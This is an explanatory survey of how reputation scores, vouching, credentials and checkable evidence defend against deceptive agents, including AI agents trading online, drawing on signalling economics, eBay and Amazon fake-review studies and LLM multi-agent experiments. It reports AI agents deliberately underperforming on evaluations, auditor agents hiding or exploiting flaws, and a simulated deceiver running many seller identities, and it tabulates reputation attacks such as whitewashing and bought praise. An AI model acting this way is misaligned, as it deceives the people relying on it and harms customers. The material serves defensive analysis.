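# Reputation, vouching, credentials and evidence as defences against deceptive agents online

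## What can an agent misrepresent, and what could make its word believable?

Anyone dealing with a stranger online must decide whether to trust what the stranger says about itself or the world enough to act on it. Buyers on auction sites and employers of remote workers have faced this problem for decades. AI agents now face it too, sometimes on both sides of a deal. These are programs in which a language model plans a task, acts through software tools and adjusts to the results. Current defences against deception include reputation scores, vouching by others, verifiable credentials, and checks of the claim against evidence. These four differ considerably in the resources a deceiver needs to defeat them.

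In this section, an agent is any participant, human or software, that acts online for itself or for someone else. A representation is anything an agent says or implies about its identity, authority, ability, past conduct or the world. The relying party is the person or agent that must decide whether to act on a representation. Every AI agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can answer for it. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its configuration, meaning its model, instructions, tools and memory.

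Trade between AI agents grew quickly in 2026. One channel is x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service within an ordinary web request. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. It lists tools that check code for security flaws among the things agents can buy. In June, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where AI agents hire each other and settle payments, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

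These figures need some discounting, because more than 87% of the x402 payments were for less than ten cents, and a count of payments does not show how many buyers already knew the seller. In consumer markets, the share of transactions made through agents is tiny. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that about 500 of roughly 320 million Uber rides and orders in the last week of October came through AI agents. Still, some agents now deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

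### Hiring a code auditor

Suppose a company wants an outsider to check a program that takes customers' payments for security flaws before release, and it asks an AI agent to hire one. The agent finds a dozen other agents that offer code audits for about $200, but it hasn't dealt with any of them before.

When an audit report lists no flaws, the company that bought it cannot tell whether the auditor searched hard and found nothing or did not search at all. An auditor that finds a flaw can also keep quiet about it and later use it to rob the company's customers. A dishonest auditor can exploit each of the five kinds of representation.

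| Representation | What the auditor says | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A well-known security firm operates it | A stranger copied the firm's name |
| Authority | The firm lets it sign contracts and receive confidential code | The firm does run it, but only to answer customers' questions |
| Ability | It finds flaws in payment software | It misses most flaws of that sort |
| Past conduct | It has audited 400 programs without a complaint | It has audited nine, and two clients complained |
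| Facts about the world | A code library that the program uses has no known flaws | The library's maintainers announced a serious flaw last week |

Supporting a claim in one row does little to support the claims in the others. The buyer's agent may establish that the security firm runs the auditor and still not know whether the auditor is competent or whether the firm authorised it to sign anything. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) treats authority as a separate problem and says companies will need new ways to verify that an agent may act for the user it claims to represent. The finished audit report spans several rows because it contains claims about both what the auditor did and the state of the code.

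### Why a bare statement carries little information

Suppose 30 of every 100 agents offering audits are competent, but all 100 call themselves experts, since any agent can easily make that claim. A buyer who reads the claim should still put the chance of competence at 30%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral because it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and so leaves every prior belief unchanged.

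An agent's claim to be expert becomes more believable only as fewer incompetent agents make it. If half of the 70 incompetent agents could not or would not call themselves expert, 30 of the 65 agents making the claim would be competent, or 46%. If nine in ten of the incompetent agents made no such claim, the share would be 30 of 37, or 81%.

Economists call statements that are free to make, non-binding and impossible to check cheap talk. Such statements can still convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike.

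A small example shows why the auditor's answers are vague. The auditor knows how many hours of computing the job needs, anywhere from zero to ten, with every length equally likely. The buyer wants to fund exactly that number, and the auditor would like one hour more. Exact answers are not stable. If the buyer believed them, the auditor would add an hour, and the buyer would learn to subtract it. Two vague answers are stable. "Under three hours" leads the buyer to fund 1.5 hours, the middle of the range, and "over three hours" leads it to fund 6.5. An auditor with a job of exactly three hours would like four, which is 2.5 hours from either amount, so it gains nothing by switching. Auditors with shorter jobs prefer the low answer, and those with longer jobs prefer the high one. With three ranges, the auditor would again sometimes gain by misreporting, and if it wanted 2.5 extra hours or more,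 the buyer could learn nothing from its answers.

Auditors and buyers have almost completely opposed interests when auditors describe their own ability. Good and bad auditors both want the buyer to think as highly of them as possible, so the buyer needs something other than their word to tell them apart.

### Costs, futures and evidence

One remedy is a signal that costs a liar more than it costs an honest party. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which the signal is education. Less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers get no education if 2 − *y\** < 1, which requires *y\** > 1. More able workers get *y\** units if 2 − *y\**/2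 > 1, which requires *y\** < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though the education makes nobody more productive.

Education sorts the two groups only because it is harder for one than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. A handsome website is a poor signal of auditing skill because a bad auditor can get one as easily as a good auditor can. A good score at finding hidden flaws in a hard set of programs is a better signal, as long as a bad auditor cannot look up the answers. A deposit that an agent forfeits if it is found to have cheated can also work, because a cheat expects to lose it more often than an honest agent does.

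Signals can also be wasteful, even for those who send them. With Spence's education threshold at 1.5, a more able worker keeps 1.25 after paying for education. If employers could not tell workers apart, they would pay everyone the average, which is more than 1.25 whenever the less able make up under three quarters of the workforce.

Another remedy is the prospect of future business that a liar would lose. Spence remarks that people who expect to return to a market often have reason to report accurately, while job seekers, who appear seldom, do not. Klein and Leffler (1981) applied the idea to product quality. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises their model as one in which prices stay above marginal cost and sellers keep quality high to protect their future profits.

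If the auditor charges $200 and a proper audit costs it $160 in computing, an honest job earns $40. Skipping the work saves $160, so honesty pays only if the auditor expects at least four more jobs that it would lose by cheating. If it could instead exploit a hidden flaw for $50,000, it would need to expect at least 1,250. This also assumes that buyers find out about the cheating and that the auditor cannot come back under another name. In a market where most payments are under ten cents, the future profit at risk may be far less than one well-placed lie could earn.

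The remaining remedy is evidence that the relying party can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that may hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. If the label promises at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. Buyers likewise take silence to mean that the box is empty. This reasoning pushes even a monopolist to disclose fully.

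Milgrom reaches a similar result for a salesman who may conceal data about a product but may not misreport them. The result explicitly assumes that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when something is missing. The second condition often fails online. If an auditor tests itself on fifty programs and shows only its three best results, a buyer who does not know about the other forty-seven cannot tell that anything is missing.

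Some claims are also too vague to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, when nobody can settle what "best" means. For quality that buyers cannot verify directly, Grossman considers warranties on something they can observe. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see that it has broken down. An auditor could likewise promise a refund if anyone finds a serious flaw within a year, though the promise is worth less if the buyer is unlikely to collect.

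### Signatures, hashes and cheap identities

Nearly every scheme for checking agents uses the same two pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with a matching hash. If the audit report includes the hash of the code that the auditor examined, the buyer's agent can repeat the calculation and see whether the auditor examined the version about to go on sale or an older one.

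A digital signature relies on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Software combines the private key with the hash of a document to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact document. The signature doesn't show whether the document is true, and anyone who steals the private key can make equally valid signatures.

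An agent's only name online may be a public key, and a computer can generate a new pair of keys in a fraction of a second. This makes two attacks easy. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence. For example, eight of the dozen auditors might belong to a single operator and recommend one another. In whitewashing, an agent drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. An auditor that cheated its clients in spring can return in summer with a new key and no history. A buyer who cannot tell honest newcomers from whitewashers has to be wary of both.

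### The four mechanisms

A reputation score summarises reports or records of an agent's past conduct and is attached to an identifier. It gives the agent something to lose, as long as customers notice bad work and the identifier is hard to replace. A vouch is a participant's public statement, usually signed, that it trusts another participant. A web of trust is a network of vouches from which a buyer infers whether to trust strangers.

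A verifiable credential is a statement about a subject, signed by an issuer, that anyone can check for origin and alteration. How well it signals ability depends on how hard the issuer's test is for an unfit applicant to pass. Grounding ties a claim to evidence that the relying party can check without trusting the claimant. For example, an auditor that reports a flaw in a program can supply an input that makes it fail, and the buyer's agent can run the program on that input. The auditor has no equally simple evidence to offer that no flaws remain.

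None of these settles whether to hire. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish reputation, the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, a private threshold that the delegating party sets for the task in hand. (They also use "trust" for that party's degree of belief in the other agent, which is the quantity that has to clear the threshold.)

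The threshold depends on what the relying party stands to lose. If a sound audit is worth $1,000 to the company after the fee and a bad one costs it $9,000, hiring pays only when the probability *p* of a sound audit satisfies 1,000*p* > 9,000(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 90%. A company that had filtered out nine in ten of the incompetent claimants, and so reached 81%, should still decline. For proofreading the user manual, where a good job is worth $100 and a bad one costs $100, *p* only has to exceed 50%, so an agent with the same reputation can be worth hiring to proofread but not to audit.

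### Deception and incompetence

An auditor can be wrong without lying. Reid and colleagues note that language models tend to fabricate answers and often misstate their confidence. An AI agent may therefore declare code safe without good grounds, even if its operator never meant to mislead anyone. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when AI agents delegate to one another, the opacity of the work makes it hard to tell incompetence from malice.

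The distinction between dishonesty and incompetence matters because different remedies address each. Deposits and the threat of lost business discourage lying for gain. But an operator who sincerely believes in a poor auditor will willingly put up the deposit, and will forfeit it, if at all, only after the harm is done. Tests of ability can stop the poor auditor, but they let through a skilled one that intends to keep the most valuable flaw for itself. Direct evidence can expose a false claim whatever its cause, though the buyer may still not know whether to expect another.

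An agent that appears to lack ability may be underperforming deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues point to experiments in which frontier models did this strategically on evaluations. In the audit, the report is the same whether the auditor failed to find a flaw or left it out on purpose. To tell which happened, a buyer needs another source of evidence, such as a log of the auditor's tests that the auditor could not have edited.

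## How does a reputation score turn past conduct into a reason to trust?

A buyer can seldom tell from a single audit report whether the auditor worked hard, but the results of many past audits might show it. Some clients will have found flaws that the auditor missed, and others will have run their audited programs for a year without trouble. A reputation score built from these clients' feedback can help a buyer predict how the auditor's next job will go. It can also give the auditor a reason to work hard, because a low score could reduce the auditor's future income.

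A score can show how an agent tends to behave without giving it a reason to behave well, and the reverse is also possible. An auditor that never thinks about the future may still have a steady error rate that shows in its record. A calculating cheat may work flawlessly while its reputation is worth more than it could gain by cheating, then start cheating once that is no longer true.

### Predicting the next job

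A simple formula estimates the chance that the next job goes well:

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad reports so far. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues use a version of this formula in Cairn, a service where AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). They credit the method to the Beta reputation system that Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the buyer initially considers every success rate between 0 and 100% equally likely.

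An auditor with no reports gets a score of 0.50. One with 9 good reports and 1 bad gets 10/12, or 0.83, and one with 90 good and 10 bad gets 91/102, or 0.89. The last two have both satisfied 90% of their clients, but ten reports are weaker evidence than a hundred, so the 0.83 estimate stays closer to 0.50. It is also less certain, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the 0.89 estimate.

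The company that wanted its payment program audited needed a chance of success above 90%, so neither record is good enough. Nine good reports and no bad ones would meet the requirement (10/11, or 0.91). After one bad report, the auditor would need eighteen good ones. Scores based on short records depend heavily on the starting assumption of one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. A buyer who expects only three in ten jobs by newcomers to go well could start with 0.6 good reports and 1.4 bad ones instead, and the auditor with 9 good reports and 1 bad would then score 0.80.

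The formula assumes that the agent's chance of success is the same on every job. This assumption is wrong if the agent earned its record on easier work, or if its operator has since replaced its model. Discounting old reports is a partial remedy. In Cairn, a report loses half its weight every three days. After three days without new reports, 9 good reports and 1 bad count as 4.5 and 0.5, and the Beta estimate falls from 0.83 to 0.79. After six days, it falls to 0.72. Cairn also pulls the published score towards one half when there is little evidence, so the worst possible report on a new agent lowers its score only from 0.50 to 0.46.

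Discounting old reports reduces the evidence available for a score. With a three-day half-life, an auditor that receives one report a day never has more than the equivalent of about five undiscounted reports. Even if every report is good, its Beta estimate cannot rise above 0.85, so the company should never hire it for the audit. A thirty-day half-life would raise the maximum to 0.98, but a fall in quality would take much longer to show in the estimate.

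Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring in a simulation where some agents answered correctly with a fixed probability. The final scores differed from the true probabilities by only 0.017 on average, though conditions were favourable because the agents' error rates never changed. The system identified persistent liars perfectly when agents picked partners at random, but detection almost ceased when agents refused to deal with low scorers, because nobody gathered fresh evidence about the liars. In that case, its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.07.

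A score is also only as useful as the thing it measures. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, members accumulate "karma". Chard and colleagues used a language model to grade the quality of three comments from each of 5,000 active agents. The grades had almost no correlation with karma (0.02), and the worst-graded agents had a median karma of 117, against 116 for the best-graded. A language model's grades are an imperfect measure of quality, though a second model largely agreed with them. Karma seems to measure popularity, so it is little help to someone choosing an auditor.

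### When does a good name keep a seller honest?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a reputation as a valuable asset that an agent can put up as collateral. The more valuable the reputation, the more temptation it can offset.

Suppose a good name brings a seller an extra profit of *m* in every period, compared with what it would earn without one. Let *d* be the weight that the seller puts on a dollar in the next period relative to a dollar now. If the seller stays honest, its good name is worth *dm* from the next period, *d*²*m* from the one after, and so on. These amounts add up to *md*/(1 − *d*). If cheating once would destroy the good name for ever, honesty pays as long as the one-off gain from cheating, *G*, satisfies

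*G* ≤ *m* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

With *d* = 0.95 and *m* = $1, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or $19, so the good name deters the seller from cheating only when the gain is $19 or less.

The weight *d* reflects both the seller's impatience and the chance that it will still be trading next period. A seller that values next period's money at 99% of today's, and has a 96% chance of staying in the market, has a *d* of about 0.95. If its chance of staying falls to 50%, *d* falls to about 0.5, and the same good name deters cheating only when the gain is about $1 or less. A good name doesn't deter cheating on the seller's last job, because the seller has no future sales to lose.

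A known end date weakens reputation even more. Buyers expect cheating on the last job, so they pay nothing extra for a good name then. The seller therefore has nothing to lose by cheating on the job before, where buyers also expect cheating, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* for a game in which players take turns choosing whether to help one another. If everyone knows which round is the last, self-interested players never help, even when the whole community can see every choice.

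An unusually large job poses a similar problem, because it raises the gain from cheating now without raising the profits from later, ordinary jobs. With *d* at 0.95 and a profit of $40 a job, the auditor's reputation is worth $760 to it, assuming it would earn nothing without one. The prospect of losing that amount is enough to deter it from skipping the work but not from exploiting the $50,000 flaw.

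The condition also assumes that buyers notice cheating at once. If buyers detect and report only half of it, the $19 limit falls to $9.50. If they always detect it but take twenty periods, the seller keeps its extra profit in the meantime, and the limit is about $7.

Finally, a single bad report has to lower the score enough to deter cheating. A seller with 2,000 good reports and 1 bad has a Beta estimate of 0.9990, and a second bad report lowers it only to 0.9985. Buyers who look only at the average will hardly react. A long record helps predict a stable seller's behaviour, but it can leave that seller with little to fear from cheating once. Giving recent reports more weight restores some of the deterrent but makes less use of the evidence in older ones.

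### What a good name was worth on eBay

Sellers have a financial reason to protect a good reputation only if buyers pay more for it or buy more from those who have one. Sellers with good ratings may also have better goods and write better descriptions, so comparing prices across sellers is not enough to show that buyers are responding to reputation. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having one person sell under several names.

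Their co-author John Swanson was an established dealer in vintage postcards. On eBay, a seller's score was the number of distinct users who had left positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback, and Swanson's was above 2,000. He created seven new seller identities with no feedback and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under a new identity. He listed the two lots in different weeks at the same starting price and gave all buyers the same service.

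After the researchers dropped two pairs with mismatched starting prices, 63% of the lots under the established name sold, against 56% of those under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 18%. Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers, since people who had already left feedback for Swanson accounted for 24% of the bidding on his established listings and 11% on those under the new names.

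If *d* is 0.95 from one sale to the next, a premium of $1.23 a sale makes a good reputation worth about $23. That would deter a seller from taking the payment for a $15 lot and not sending it, but not for a $50 lot. A busy dealer expects another sale within hours, so its *d* is closer to 1 and its reputation is worth more. Resnick and colleagues did not measure how much a seller could gain by cheating, or how often it could cheat before buyers noticed, so their experiment cannot show whether the premium was large enough to keep sellers honest.

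In a smaller follow-up, the researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs. The identities with complaints sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complaints had no measurable effect on prices. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers saw only the net score on the listing and never clicked through to the details. They cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu that found the percentage of negative feedback affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

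### Inflated ratings and missing complaints

Both prediction and discipline depend on unhappy customers complaining, and many do not. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about half of eBay's buyers left feedback, and that only 1% of the feedback on sellers was negative. The business school Chicago Booth, describing research by the economists Nosko and Tadelis, reports that complaining takes more effort than staying silent and that at least one seller has sued a buyer over negative feedback.

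eBay's "percent positive" divided the number of transactions with positive feedback by the number with any feedback. Nosko and Tadelis proposed an "effective percent positive", which divides the same number by all transactions, so buyers who leave no feedback lower the score. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and receive one complaint, but 70 of the first seller's buyers leave praise and only 50 of the second's do. Their scores on eBay's measure are almost identical, at 98.6% and 98.0%, but their effective scores are 70% and 50%. A satisfied buyer may be too busy to leave feedback, so the comparison is fair only if the two sellers' customers are about equally inclined to leave it when they are happy.

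Software can make reporting easier. Cairn has an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that passes each tool call and part of its result to a small language model, which writes a rating. This may prevent ratings from going unwritten out of laziness, but a model that reads part of an audit report still cannot tell whether the auditor missed a flaw.

Customers who do leave ratings may be too generous. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online market where employers hire remote workers such as programmers. The share of jobs that earned a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in four other online marketplaces for which they had data.

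Better work could explain such a rise, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more favourable, but the predicted ratings rose much less than the actual ones. More than half of the rise came from employers giving more stars for the same level of satisfaction. Employers who called a worker's output "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

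For part of this period, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither workers nor other employers would see. About 15% said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Among those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28% still gave at least four stars publicly.

A change in the platform's policy suggests that this gap has a cause other than fear of retaliation. After ten months, the platform began to publish each worker's average private rating, in batches that generally hid which employer had given which score. Employers had little more reason to fear an angry worker than before, yet the private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to harm workers' prospects.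 In their model, each low rating does more damage as low ratings become rarer, which makes employers still more reluctant to give one.

The finding suggests that using a score to discipline workers conflicts with using it to predict their conduct. A bad rating disciplines a worker only if it has consequences, but those consequences discourage employers from giving the honest ratings needed for prediction.

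Inflated scores can still be informative. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) modelled how buyers' ratings of a seller depend on what they have already learned about it, and fitted the model to eBay data. After 25 transactions, the chance of correctly identifying the seller's type was above 95%. When nearly everyone gets top marks, a few poor ones stand out, provided that buyers can see them. The result depends on the model being right about how buyers rate. Such a model also treats a seller's type as a lasting trait, so the result is less reassuring about a seller that behaves well until a job is large enough to be worth cheating on.

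### Giving language models a reputation

Researchers have also tested whether reputations change the behaviour of AI agents. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, ran groups of 20 agents driven by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The agents' instructions made some of them public-spirited and others selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. The other games involved joining an energy-saving programme and keeping a promise to share the returns on an investment.

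With the reputation system on, each agent wrote a short assessment of its partner after every encounter and gave a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip about the partner to other agents and decide whether to deal with that partner again. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
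| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Recorded assessments mattered far more than gossip. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from agents behaving better to protect their reputations and how much from cooperative agents finding one another and shunning the rest. The agents were also reluctant to criticise, much like the employers in the labour market. About 90% of their gossip in the energy-saving game was positive.

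Zhu and colleagues separated the incentives more cleanly. In each round of their main game, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, and the donor becomes a recipient in the next round. Without gossip, nobody else learns what the donor did, so the donor gains nothing by helping. With gossip, the recipient posts a public message about the donor, and later donors can refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation. Paying *c* now then secures *b* in the next round, so helping is worthwhile if *db* ≥ *c*. If help costs $1 and is worth $5, *d* must be at least 0.2. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed, because if all players expect the others to refuse regardless of gossip, each does best by refusing too.

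The researchers tested eight language models, telling the agents to maximise their own long-run payoff. When the game had no set end and there was no gossip, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never helped. With gossip, they helped in 69% to 100% of rounds. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to help even with gossip, as the theory predicts. Some of the simpler chat models helped whether or not helping raised their payoff. One of these, the GPT-4o mini model that Ren and colleagues used, helped in 36% of rounds when nobody else could find out. The reasoning models' results are therefore better evidence that a reputation can discipline an AI agent.

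Both simulations left out much of what makes reputation hard to use online. In the game that Zhu and colleagues designed, every agent kept the same name throughout and could not create fake agents to praise it. Agents were told that messages about their conduct would stay on a permanent record that all future agents could see. The stakes never rose suddenly, and although agents were told the game was infinite, each acted as donor only about four times. The recipient also learned at once whether the donor had helped, whereas a company may need a year to find out whether its auditor missed a flaw.

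## How do deceptive agents fake or exploit a good reputation?

Many online markets let a deceptive agent praise itself under false names, drop a bad record by changing identity, or wait for an unusually large job before cheating. The AI agents in those simulations could do none of these. The first tactic falsifies the reports behind the agent's score, the second separates the agent from its score, and the third makes its past jobs a poor guide to the next one.

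| What it corrupts | Attack | What a dishonest auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Self-praise | Hires itself through fifty false identities and rates every audit as excellent |
| Reports | Bought reviews | Refunds real clients who praise it |
| Reports | False complaints | Accuses rivals of missing flaws that never existed |
| Identity | Whitewashing | Returns under a new key after cheating |
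| Identity | Buying an account | Takes over the key of a respected auditor who is retiring |
| Timing | Cheating late | Works honestly until its last job, or until a very large one |
| Context | Moving between skills | Builds a record on simple web pages, then bids for payment software |

Only the attacks on reports require a false statement about a past job. An auditor that works honestly until it steals from its richest client may have earned all its good reports, so deleting fake reviews would not stop it.

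### Bought praise

Where anyone can post a review, sellers can easily praise their own products. Amazon therefore labels reviews from people who bought the product. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) documents how sellers got round this check. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and followed about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. A reviewer bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and then received a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a cash payment averaging $6.24.

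A seller who refunds a fake reviewer's purchase gets most of the money back, because Amazon passes on the sale price minus a commission. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller about $19, including the product, tax and fees. Each genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. At a given price, the shoddier product is therefore cheaper to promote, whereas Spence's theory requires a useful signal to cost less for the better product.

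Many buyers of Amazon products with fake reviews evidently got less than they expected. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (2021), a shorter account of the study, reports that average weekly ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 in the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, while the share of one-star reviews rose sharply. Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be harmless if good sellers, expecting more repeat business, buy more of them than bad sellers do, much as they might advertise more. The fall in ratings is evidence against this, though ratings are an imperfect measure of harm.

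Average sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20 when sellers began recruiting reviewers. Sellers often cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 to isolate the effect of the recruited reviews. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the deletion got little benefit. Compared with their products, those whose sellers recruited at other times improved in sales rank by about 16%.

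Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on the products in the study, but took more than 100 days on average. The average recruitment campaign lasted 23 days, so sellers could profit long before Amazon deleted the reviews.

False complaints have been less attractive because a seller must pay a rival the full price to post a verified one, and the customers the rival loses may go to someone else. That protection weakens as prices fall, since a false complaint about a ten-cent service costs only ten cents. False complaints also do more damage in a market where nearly every seller has top marks.

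Language models can write a review for almost nothing, but the text was never the main expense of a fake review on Amazon. Sellers recruited Americans who had already posted reviews, because Amazon's filters were more likely to catch bots and writers with poor English. A language model can fix poor English, but it does not supply the purchase or the account history. Machine-written praise is therefore a greater threat where reviewers do not have to buy anything, or where purchases cost cents. The operator of a ten-cent service could have its own agents buy it repeatedly and review it, losing only the transaction fees. Feedback on ERC-8004, a 2025 Ethereum standard for public registries of AI agents, faces this problem too.

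Enforcement against fake reviews began slowly. A study by He and colleagues mentions a US Federal Trade Commission case against a seller of weight-loss supplements in 2019 and an investigation opened by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority in 2020. Both countries now have more explicit rules. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, with civil penalties for violations. The UK's ban took effect in April 2025, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Regulators still have to find the offender. The researchers matched about 70% of the Amazon products in their study to US trademark records, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China. An AI agent known only by its public key may be even harder to trace.

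### Why cheap names hurt honest newcomers

Whitewashing harms more people than those the cheat has robbed. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. In each period, some players leave and the same number of newcomers replace them.

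If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who defected in the previous period. A defector gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next period, so players cooperate as long as they are likely to stay in the game. If new names are free, a defector can come back as a newcomer, and if others cooperate with newcomers, it can keep defecting and changing its name indefinitely.

A community can deter cheats from starting again as newcomers by having newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players change each period, established players must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time for a cheat to lose as much by starting again as it gained by cheating. A more drastic solution is for everyone to stop cooperating after a single defection. This works in theory, but one malicious player or one mistyped key would then end cooperation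 for the whole community.

Established players have to be better off than newcomers by enough to make a change of name unattractive. This penalises honest newcomers too, and the community loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation, or 14% if a quarter of the players change each period. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. The least wasteful way to create the gap is to let established players take from newcomers. Starting newcomers on small jobs wastes more, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose.

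John Swanson paid dues of this kind when he sold on eBay under new identities and got lower prices. Dues deter cheating only when they cost more than the cheater would gain. To deter an auditor from stealing $50,000, buyers would have to make every honest new auditor give up a similar sum.

An entry fee makes the dues explicit. If the system shares the fees among existing participants, no value is lost overall, but people who expect to leave soon may not recover what they paid, and others may stay only to collect. If the system keeps the fees, the fees can exclude poor participants without deterring rich ones. Suppose that a tenth of the players leave each period and that a rich player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. The fee must exceed 100 points to outweigh the rich player's 1-point gain from defecting, but a fee that high keeps out a poor player, who can expect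 only about 10 points from their whole time in the game.

Friedman and Resnick prefer names that a person can obtain only once. A trusted intermediary checks each applicant's real identity and issues one name per person for a given setting, such as a group of auction sites. Participants then distrust anyone without such a name. The intermediary does not need to learn which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare this to an applicant writing the new name on a letter and sealing it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. Cryptography can do the same with digital signatures.

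This removes the need for dues, but someone who can borrow or buy other people's identities can still collect several names. Using one name across the whole internet would let a bad record follow a cheat everywhere, but it would also link activities that honest people have good reason to keep apart. For AI agents, the limit on names would have to apply to operators, since an operator can start any number of agents.

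### Bought accounts and multiple sellers

A cheat can skip the dues by buying a name that someone else has already established. The honest auditor in the earlier example valued its reputation at $760, but a buyer planning a $50,000 theft could pay far more. Such sales may also have a benefit. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately gives its owner a reason to behave well until the end, so a retiring auditor would still have something to lose on its last job. But after the sale, clients would be relying on a record that contains no information about the new owner.

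An operator can also trade under several names at once. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a used-car market in which one deceiver controls up to nine of the twelve sellers and advertises poor cars as better ones. Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputations while the deceiver's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the language-model buyers did not use this difference systematically. The deceiver took less than 5% of revenue with three identities and 10% to 17% with nine, which was still far below its share of the sellers. The deception also hurt honest sellers, because suspicious buyers made about 40% fewer bids.

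### Choosing when to cheat

A good reputation gives buyers little protection on a seller's last job, and sellers seem to take advantage of this. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Cabral and Hortaçsu that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

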